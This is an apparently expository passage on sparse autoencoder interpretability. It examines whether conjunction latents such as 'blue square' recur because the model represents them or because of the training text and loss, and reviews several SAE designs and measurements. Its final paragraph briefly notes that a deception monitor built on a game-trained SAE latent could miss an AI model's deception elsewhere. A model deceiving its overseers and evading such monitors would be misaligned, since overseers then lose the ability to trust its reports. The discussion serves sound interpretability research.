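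Jin and colleagues trained five SAEs of each design on Gemma-2-2B, each with 65,536 latents, of which 100 were active on average. The composition score below is the average cosine between each latent and the one most similar to it. OrtSAE is an earlier design that penalises similar decoder directions, much as Till had proposed.

| Design | Composition score | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.333 | 0.191 |
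| Matryoshka | 0.187 | 0.036 |
| OrtSAE | 0.104 | 0.082 |
| C2R | 0.099 | 0.066 |

The table confirms that Matryoshka training reduces both problems and is still the best of the four on absorption. The low composition scores of OrtSAE and C2R are less impressive than they look, because both designs penalize the similarity that the score measures. Such a penalty can also affect real features, and Jin and colleagues caution that C2R may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately similar.

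The "consistency" in the method's full name refers to tokens within a batch. The composition scores hardly varied between the five runs (95% intervals of at most ±0.0004), but two dictionaries can have the same average similarity without sharing any latents.

### Trees and one-at-a-time encoders

Cao and colleagues build the hierarchy into their Tree SAE, where a latent can have one parent and can fire only when that parent fires. If "blue square" is a child of "blue", then "blue" has to fire on blue squares. But "blue square" cannot also be a child of "square", so absorption can still stop "square" from firing on them.

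The rule also allows a new kind of conjunction latent. If "blue" supplies the colour, its child could point along the plain square direction. Because of the gate, this child would fire only on blue squares. A child of "red" could have the same direction and fire only on red squares. Both would match "square" by decoder direction, although each fires on a conjunction.

On GPT-2 small, with 24,576 latents, Tree SAEs had slightly higher composition scores than Matryoshka SAEs and much lower scores than TopK SAEs. They also reconstructed activations better than either. The composition score doesn't measure how many of their latents fire on conjunctions through the gate.

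Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, change the encoder instead. Their Matching Pursuit SAE selects the latent whose direction best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder, which is perpendicular to the direction just used. They tested it on a tree like the one above, varying the similarity between sibling features. Matryoshka SAEs kept parents and children separate but made sibling latents point away from each other. The Matching Pursuit SAE recovered both the parent-child and the sibling relations, as long as the siblings were not too similar.

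However, whenever the dictionary contains a latent for a product conjunction, this encoder wrongly selects it over the component latents. Suppose the dictionary contains "blue", "square" and "blue square", and the activation is $\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}$. The fit is 1 for each component and $\sqrt2$ for the conjunction, so the encoder selects "blue square". This leaves no residual, so "blue" and "square" don't activate.

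The published measurements fit this account. In vision models, Costa and colleagues found that the dictionary as a whole contains more overlapping directions than ordinary SAEs do, but that the latents active on any one input overlap less. On GPT-2, Cao and colleagues found that the design did worse than TopK on absorption and splitting, and that its latents were more similar to one another. A hierarchical design can therefore handle parent and child features well and still favour conjunctions.

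### Do hierarchical dictionaries agree between runs?

A hierarchy could make runs more alike by ruling out some of the arrangements that are equally good under an ordinary loss. HierarchicalTopK, which nests sparsity levels instead of dictionary sizes, had more stable latents than TopK on GPT-2. The evidence is mixed for designs that nest dictionary sizes.

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, treat every latent as its own nesting level. They prove that the best such SAE recovers the true features in order of frequency, provided that each activation has only one sparse code. The proof doesn't cover the case that matters most here, a dictionary with "blue", "square" and a "blue square" latent that is exactly their sum, because that dictionary can represent a blue square in two ways.

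They first tested the designs on artificial data with 100 features in 80 dimensions, five of them active at a time. The figures are average cosines after one-to-one matching:

| Design | Between two runs | With the true features |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Matryoshka, fixed levels | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Matryoshka, random levels | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Ordered | 0.66 | 0.81 |

Matryoshka training did not improve agreement between runs. In the first three rows, two runs resemble each other more than either resembles the ground truth, so some of their agreement is shared error. In a second artificial test, ordered SAEs agreed between runs about as well as the best of the other designs.

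On Gemma-2-2B, with 4,096 latents and nine seeds, ordered SAEs were less consistent across seeds than Matryoshka SAEs over the whole dictionary. They were more consistent only among the early latents, up to a point between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048. The order of their latents was more consistent than in Matryoshka SAEs, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.8 between runs. For Matryoshka SAEs with fixed levels, the correlation was about zero within the first 128 latents, which formed a single level, and around 0.5 beyond that. This fits the earlier point that nesting does not distinguish latents within one level.

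Wang and colleagues also trained SAEs for Pythia-70M on two different text collections. Agreement between two SAEs was 0.1 to 0.2 lower when they were trained on different text. But ordered SAEs that started from the same seed reached an average cosine similarity of 0.8 across the two collections, and their latents were in nearly the same order. Wang and colleagues suspect that the later latents had barely moved from their starting weights. A researcher who changes the text should therefore change the seed too, so that such latents aren't counted as recurring.

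*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* describes a way to look for latents that stay useful through repeated training. After training a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the researchers scored each latent in the smallest level by its activation times the slope of the model's prediction loss along the latent's direction. They kept the smallest set that accounted for 90% of the total score, froze those latents' encoder weights and retrained everything else from scratch. After seven rounds, 197 latents were in both of the last two selections.

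These latents survived partly because each round started with the encoder directions from the last, but each also had to prove useful again with a new decoder direction. When the researchers froze 197 random encoder directions instead, the SAE soon stopped using them. The number of survivors depended heavily on sparsity. In shorter trials, many latents carried over when an average of 160 or 320 were active, but few did at 80 or below.

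The selection rule may even favour conjunction artifacts. If the slope of the loss is $\mathbf{g}$, a "blue square" latent firing at $\sqrt2$ gets a score of

$$\left|\sqrt2\;\mathbf{g}\cdot\frac{\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}}{\sqrt2}\right| = |\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{b}|$$

When both components push the prediction in the same direction, the conjunction's score is the sum of theirs, so it ranks above both, even if later layers read colour and shape separately.

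## Does recurrence show that the model represents the conjunction?

Recurrence alone is weak evidence that a model represents a conjunction. A latent that recurs is unlikely to be an arbitrary result of one run, but the training text can make a conjunction recur as reliably as one that the model uses. Changing what the runs have in common or measuring the model's own activations gives better evidence.

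### The argument in four steps

Suppose SAEs trained from many seeds all contain a "blue square" latent. The argument that the model represents blue squares as a unit goes like this:

1. The latent recurs.
2. Chance would not produce such close matches.
3. So something that the runs share produces them.
4. What the runs share is the model's representation of blue squares.

The first step needs a matching rule that distinguishes "blue square" from "blue", because the usual threshold cannot. With such a rule, the second step is sound, because unrelated directions almost never match. The third step follows from the second, but the fourth does not follow, because the runs share much more than the model.

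The runs being compared usually share the loss, the SAE design, the dictionary size, the sparsity setting and the text, often in the same order. Gerasimov and colleagues, for example, keep a store of 262,144 token activations and draw training batches from it in the same random order in every run, so that only the starting weights differ. This is the right way to isolate the effect of the starting weights, but the other things the runs share could still cause the same latents to recur.

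Some SAEs even share a seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, DeepMind's public collection of SAEs trained on its Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. A "blue square" latent that appears in two Gemma Scope SAEs has therefore not recurred across seeds. An earlier study used these SAEs to match latents between neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think its positive results probably depended on the shared seed.

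The training loss can also make runs agree. Dorrell shows that if a dictionary has at least $N(N+1)/2$ latents for $N$ data points, the training problem can be rewritten as a convex one, which has no inferior local optima. Every run that trains to completion then reaches the same minimum loss, whatever later layers do with the activations. This is a theoretical limit, since a million tokens would require about 500 billion latents. At realistic widths the loss has many local optima, and Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to them. So both agreement and disagreement can come from the training problem rather than from how the model represents a conjunction.

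Co-occurrence in the text can also make a conjunction latent recur. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which two features always occur together in the data, so no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Every seed could then produce a single latent for the pair, even if later layers use the two features separately.

Every latent depends partly on the model, because the autoencoder is trained on the model's activations. But the model may have only separate directions for "blue" and "square". If the text often mentions the two together, the sparsity incentive can lead the autoencoder to learn a single latent for "blue square".

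### What one recurrence is worth

Bayes' rule makes the weakness of the argument easy to see. Let $G$ mean that the conjunction is genuine (the model represents it as a unit), $A$ that it is an artifact, and $R$ that it recurs in a new run. Then

$$P(G\mid R)=\frac{P(R\mid G)\,P(G)}{P(R\mid G)\,P(G)+P(R\mid A)\,P(A)}$$

Only the difference between the two recurrence rates matters. The rates below are invented, and in both rows the researcher initially considers the conjunction equally likely to be genuine or an artifact.

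| What changes in the new run | Genuine conjunctions recur | Artifacts recur | Belief after a recurrence | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the seed | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| A design that discourages artifacts | 70% | 20% | 78% | 27% |

With a new seed, a recurrence raises the researcher's belief only from 50% to 51%, because genuine conjunctions nearly always recur but artifacts recur almost as often. Fewer genuine conjunctions recur under the second design, but a recurrence there is much more informative because few artifacts recur. A Matryoshka SAE could be such a design for a given pair if both components are in an inner level.

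Running more seeds may add little to the weak evidence from each one. Gerasimov and colleagues found that most latents reappear either in nearly every run or in almost none. Suppose 95% of genuine conjunctions and 90% of artifacts recur in every run, and the rest never recur. Belief that the latent represents a genuine conjunction is then 51% after the first recurrence and stays there, because any latent that recurs once will recur in every later run. Multiplying by the ratio of 95 to 90 for each run would raise belief to 63% after ten recurrences and to 99% after 95, but this assumes that every artifact has an independent 90% chance of recurring in each run.

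More seeds can help rule out only artifacts that depend on the seed. Suppose half of all artifacts are arbitrary choices that recur 10% of the time, and the other half are shorthands for common pairs that recur 95% of the time, as often as genuine conjunctions. One recurrence then raises the probability that a latent is a genuine conjunction from 50% to 64%, and a second raises it to 66%, but further recurrences can't raise it above 67%. By then the arbitrary choices are nearly ruled out, and a new seed can't separate the shorthands from the genuine conjunctions. After two or three seeds, a researcher would learn more from changing the text or the design.

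In the first row of the table, a failure to recur lowers belief to 33% because the invented rates make failures very rare for genuine conjunctions. If genuine conjunctions failed 40% of the time and artifacts 50%, a failure would lower belief only to 44%. SAEs miss real properties fairly often in practice. The latents for amino acids in the protein model recurred only 56% of the time, and short training or a different choice of axes can also prevent a match. A failure does show that the text and the loss did not guarantee that the latent would appear in every run.

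Nobody can yet replace the invented rates with measured ones. That would require one rate for conjunctions known to be genuine and another for known artifacts, and the comparisons between seeds described earlier don't give a separate rate even for conjunction latents as a whole.

### What happens with an untrained model

Gerasimov and colleagues tested the shared causes by keeping them and removing what the model had learned. They trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, using the same SAE settings as for the trained GPT-2. A large share of the trained model's latents stayed stable over a wide range of matching thresholds, but most of the random model's latents were unstable. The random model's SAEs could still get high scores for their latents' descriptions.

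The second finding agrees with a larger study by Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of each. A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, and they then tested whether it could use the descriptions to recognise the tokens on which the latents fired. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. As a control, they gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, and the scores fell nearly to chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones, which fits an earlier result from one-layer models.

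Heap and colleagues did find that latents in later layers of the trained models fired on a wider variety of tokens, while those in the randomised models mostly fired on one token or a few, at every depth. One explanation they offer is that the text is already sparse and a random network passes on much of this structure. An SAE could then describe the network correctly even though the network has learned nothing.

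In the control, the text and the SAE's training objective were not enough to make most latents recur, so something that GPT-2 learned must contribute to recurrence in general. This is an advantage of stability over description scores.

The control is much weaker evidence about conjunctions. A latent can be shorthand for "blue" and "square" together only if the model has directions for each, and a random GPT-2 has not learned any. If its latents mostly respond to single tokens, it will also have few latents such as "the" in physics, which depend on both a token and its context. The control removes the components along with any conjunction the model represents, so we can't tell from the collapse which of the two made a conjunction latent recur in the trained model.

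A better control would keep the components and remove only what the model adds for the pair. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) checks a measurement on artificial data of this kind, in which the effects of two variables add exactly. Researchers could train SAEs on such data from several seeds. If a "blue square" latent recurred as often there as it does with the real activations, its recurrence would not be evidence that the model represents the conjunction as a unit.

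### Changing the training text

Changing the training text usually changes a dictionary more than changing the seed does. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* compares SAEs with 12,288 latents for one layer of GPT-2 small. About 55% of latents had a match when only the seed changed, compared with 6% to 29% when the text changed. The match rate was lowest between TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories, and RedPajama, which is largely web text. It was highest between RedPajama and the Pile, another broad collection. Changing the SAE design or the sparsity had a smaller effect than changing the text, with 33% to 60% of latents matching.

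These figures come from one small model, and the author says the many-to-one matching rule may have made them too high. They are lower than the 26% to 59% that Peng and colleagues found for a text-embedding model, but both studies show that much of a dictionary depends on the text.

This doesn't mean that 71% to 94% of the latents are artifacts. An SAE trained on children's stories will have no latent for legal citations, even if the model has a feature for them. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features*, a post about whether SAEs recover what a model uses, distinguishes such missing latents from latents that exist only because a concept is common in the SAE's training text. Only the second kind counts against an SAE. The post gives the example of a model trained without Wikipedia and an SAE trained on that model's activations on Wikipedia articles. The SAE might well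 learn a latent for Wikipedia's citation format, though nothing in the model's training would have led it to reserve a direction for that format.

For a conjunction, the most useful thing to change is how often its components occur together. Blue squares should become rare in the text while blue circles and red squares stay common. Some blue squares should remain, because without them no SAE could learn a latent for blue squares, whether or not the model represents them as a unit.

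A short calculation shows why this could separate the two cases. Suppose again that the activation on a blue square is $\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}+\eta\mathbf{u}$, where $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are the component directions and $\eta\mathbf{u}$ is whatever the model adds for the pair. With an L1 penalty of weight $\lambda$, and ignoring the slight shrinkage it causes, a "blue square" latent lowers the loss on each blue square by

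$$2\lambda+\eta^2-\lambda\sqrt{2+\eta^2}$$

compared with using the "blue" and "square" latents. With $\lambda = 0.1$ this is 0.059 when the model adds nothing ($\eta = 0$) and 1.03 when the added part is as strong as a component ($\eta = 1$), about 17 times as much. Now make blue squares ten times rarer. The shorthand is worth a tenth of what it was, and another latent may take its place in the dictionary. The genuine conjunction still saves more in total than the shorthand did on the original text.

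The test is weaker when the model adds only a little for the pair. At $\eta = 0.3$, the saving is about 2.5 times that of the shorthand. A very wide dictionary may also have room for the shorthand after the change, so a latent that still appears after the change in a medium-sized dictionary is better evidence. As with any change of text, the new run needs a new seed.

Neither Peng and colleagues nor *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* ran this test. Both switched between whole collections of text, which changes how common the components are as well as how often they occur together.

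### Measuring the pair in the model

The most direct evidence doesn't need an SAE. A researcher gives the model four kinds of text that differ only in colour and shape, and combines the average activations:

$$\boldsymbol{\Delta}=\mathbf{x}_{\text{blue square}}-\mathbf{x}_{\text{blue circle}}-\mathbf{x}_{\text{red square}}+\mathbf{x}_{\text{red circle}}$$

If each activation is the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction, these terms cancel, so $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$ is zero. If the model also adds $\eta\mathbf{u}$ on blue squares only, $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$ equals $\eta\mathbf{u}$. The same contrast works for "the" in physics, where the four cases are "the" in physics, "the" in other text, other words in physics, and other words in other text.

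Researchers usually report the size of this interaction as a share. They split the differences among the four activations into a colour effect $\mathbf{A}$, a shape effect $\mathbf{B}$ and an interaction $\mathbf{I}$ (a quarter of $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$), and compute

$$\frac{\|\mathbf{I}\|^2}{\|\mathbf{A}\|^2+\|\mathbf{B}\|^2+\|\mathbf{I}\|^2}$$

The share is zero when colour and shape simply add. It is one third when each of the four combinations has its own perpendicular direction and colour and shape have no separate directions. But if the model has perpendicular colour and shape directions, and adds an equally strong direction for blue squares alone, the share is only about 5%. So the share can be small even when one combination has a sizeable pair term.

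A non-zero interaction share isn't enough to show that the model represents the conjunction either. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, trained small networks on an artificial language in which words and grammatical classes had purely additive effects. Networks with a ReLU still developed an interaction. Its median share was only 0.6% in the widest networks, but the interaction was statistically distinguishable from zero in 45% of runs, when 5% would be expected by chance. Sampling noise can also produce a non-zero share. In *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, data that were additive by construction gave an average share of 5.2%.

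### What the measurements have found

Houghton and colleagues then measured real language models, using words such as "walk" that can be a noun or a verb. Such combinations of word and class are close to a kind of conjunction that SAEs learn, such as the latents for "talk" in different grammatical roles. In six models, the interaction between word and class was below 1% at the input and rose with depth, reaching 10% to 24% by the last layer for nouns and verbs, and 5% to 9% for subjects and objects. The word itself accounted for most of the rest.

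They also removed the general direction that separates nouns from verbs and trained a classifier on what was left. The classifier still distinguished a word's noun uses from its verb uses with 94% accuracy in the largest Pythia model they tested, so the difference between "walk" as a noun and "walk" as a verb is partly specific to the word. Noun and verb uses also tend to occur in different contexts, but the researchers estimate that context accounts for only a small part of the interaction. This is good evidence that models represent some pairs of word and class as more than the sum of the two. The study did not test whether later layers use the extra part.

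Other variables are closer to additive. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* measures how models represent two time-related variables, one for the language of a text and one for its topic. The interaction averaged 10.1%, compared with 5.2% for the additive data and about 50% when the labels were shuffled. An additive model predicted new documents slightly better than a model with a separate value for each of the nine combinations (81% of the variance explained, compared with 78%). An SAE could still learn nine conjunction latents from such activations, but most of what they represented would be the sum of the two variables' separate effects.

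In *Shared relations, specific choices*, Shu (2026) tested whether the model uses the interaction. Shu gave GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B short texts that assign a colour to each of two people, such as "Lina is red" and "Niko is blue", followed by a question about one of them. In the middle layers, the interaction between the two colours had a share of 49% to 82%. In a comparison task on grammatical number, the share stayed below 10%.

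The model would need a share of no more than one third to give each combination its own direction. A larger share means that the activation mainly distinguishes cases where the two people have the same colour from cases where their colours differ. That is a relation between two people rather than a conjunction of two properties of one object.

Shu then removed the interaction from the activations and put back a direction estimated from texts with different names. In all three models, this brought the model's preference for the right answer closer to its original value than either a random direction of the same length or the same direction reversed did. The models therefore use the interaction, though the advantage over a random direction was small, at most 0.009 in the difference between the two answers' scores. In Qwen, adding the same direction at the same strength strengthened the preference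 in one kind of prompt and weakened it in another.

The same study contains the published measurement closest to "blue square". When the texts gave both colours and shapes, the interaction between colour and shape had a share of only 0.09% to 1.08%. This suggests that these models keep the two properties almost entirely separate, at least at the point in the question where Shu measured them. The models could still combine colour and shape where the text describes the object. The figure may also pool colour-shape pairs from the same object with pairs from two different objects.

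### From a measured interaction to a feature

Applying the same contrast to an SAE's latents instead of the activations can mislead. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared the latents that fire on a noun with and without adjectives in front of it. Adding adjectives typically switched off 20% to 60% of the noun's latents. If latents simply added up, "yellow shovel" would keep the "shovel" latents and add some for "yellow". The pattern was similar in Matryoshka SAEs, so absorption is probably not the main reason.

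Many of these latents had been active on the same word in earlier layers, and about 80% of those were now only weakly suppressed, with values close to zero before the SAE's cut-off. A small change in the activation can switch such a latent off. The number of latents that change is therefore a poor measure of how far the model departs from a sum.

Once researchers have found an interaction in the activations, they can test whether later layers use it by subtracting it on blue squares only, leaving the colour and shape directions in place, and running the rest of the model. If later layers do use it, the effect should differ from that of subtracting a random direction of the same length. Bricken and colleagues suggested that a direction for "the" in physics would help the model predict the next word more precisely. If so, removing the interaction should make those predictions worse, and more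 so on "the" in physics than elsewhere.

Testing the output alone can wrongly suggest that the layer where the SAE was trained represents a conjunction. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) proposes a measure that keeps different subsets of the latents active on an input and checks how well the sum of their individual effects predicts the model's behaviour. Interactions account for the rest. If "blue" and "square" have a joint effect that neither has alone, later layers must combine them, but they can do so from two separate directions. The model might then have a feature for blue squares two layers later and none in the SAE's layer.

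So the contrast in the activations and the test of later layers are both necessary. An interaction that later layers don't use may be a by-product of the network's nonlinearities. If there is no interaction but the output depends on the combination, the components are probably separate in this layer and combined in later ones. In either case, a "blue square" latent could recur in every SAE.

### Does it matter whether the model has the unit?

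Some researchers would say that this sets too high a standard. Paulo and Belrose treat finding latents as a search for useful ways to divide activation space into categories, which one can then divide further. On this view, an SAE is a tool for describing and steering a model, and nobody needs to show that its latents are the model's own units. Recurrence is still valuable because it means a description from one run will hold in another. A recurring "blue square" latent may be a good way to find blue squares even if the model represents "blue" and "square" separately.

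The realist view is that an explanation of a model should use the parts the model uses. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features* asks for features to be a property of the model's weights, recognisable without the dataset. It proposes a test in which someone is given five directions from an SAE and five invented ones with similar properties, and tries to tell which are which by studying the model, with at most a single prompt. For conjunctions, the invented directions should be sums of real components, such as "blue" plus "circle". Random directions would be too easy to spot, since a model may well respond in a special way to any mixture of directions it uses.

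The pragmatic view is reasonable as long as the latent is used on text similar to the SAE's training data. The post gives the example of an SAE trained on a model playing strategy games, which might learn a latent for strategic deception when the model relies on a more general feature for power dynamics. A monitor built on that latent would miss deception outside the games. A "blue square" shorthand could instead fire wrongly on a text that contains a blue circle and a red square. Someone who only wants a reliable detector therefore has a practical reason to test the latent on text where the components appear separately, and recurrence across seeds can't replace that test.
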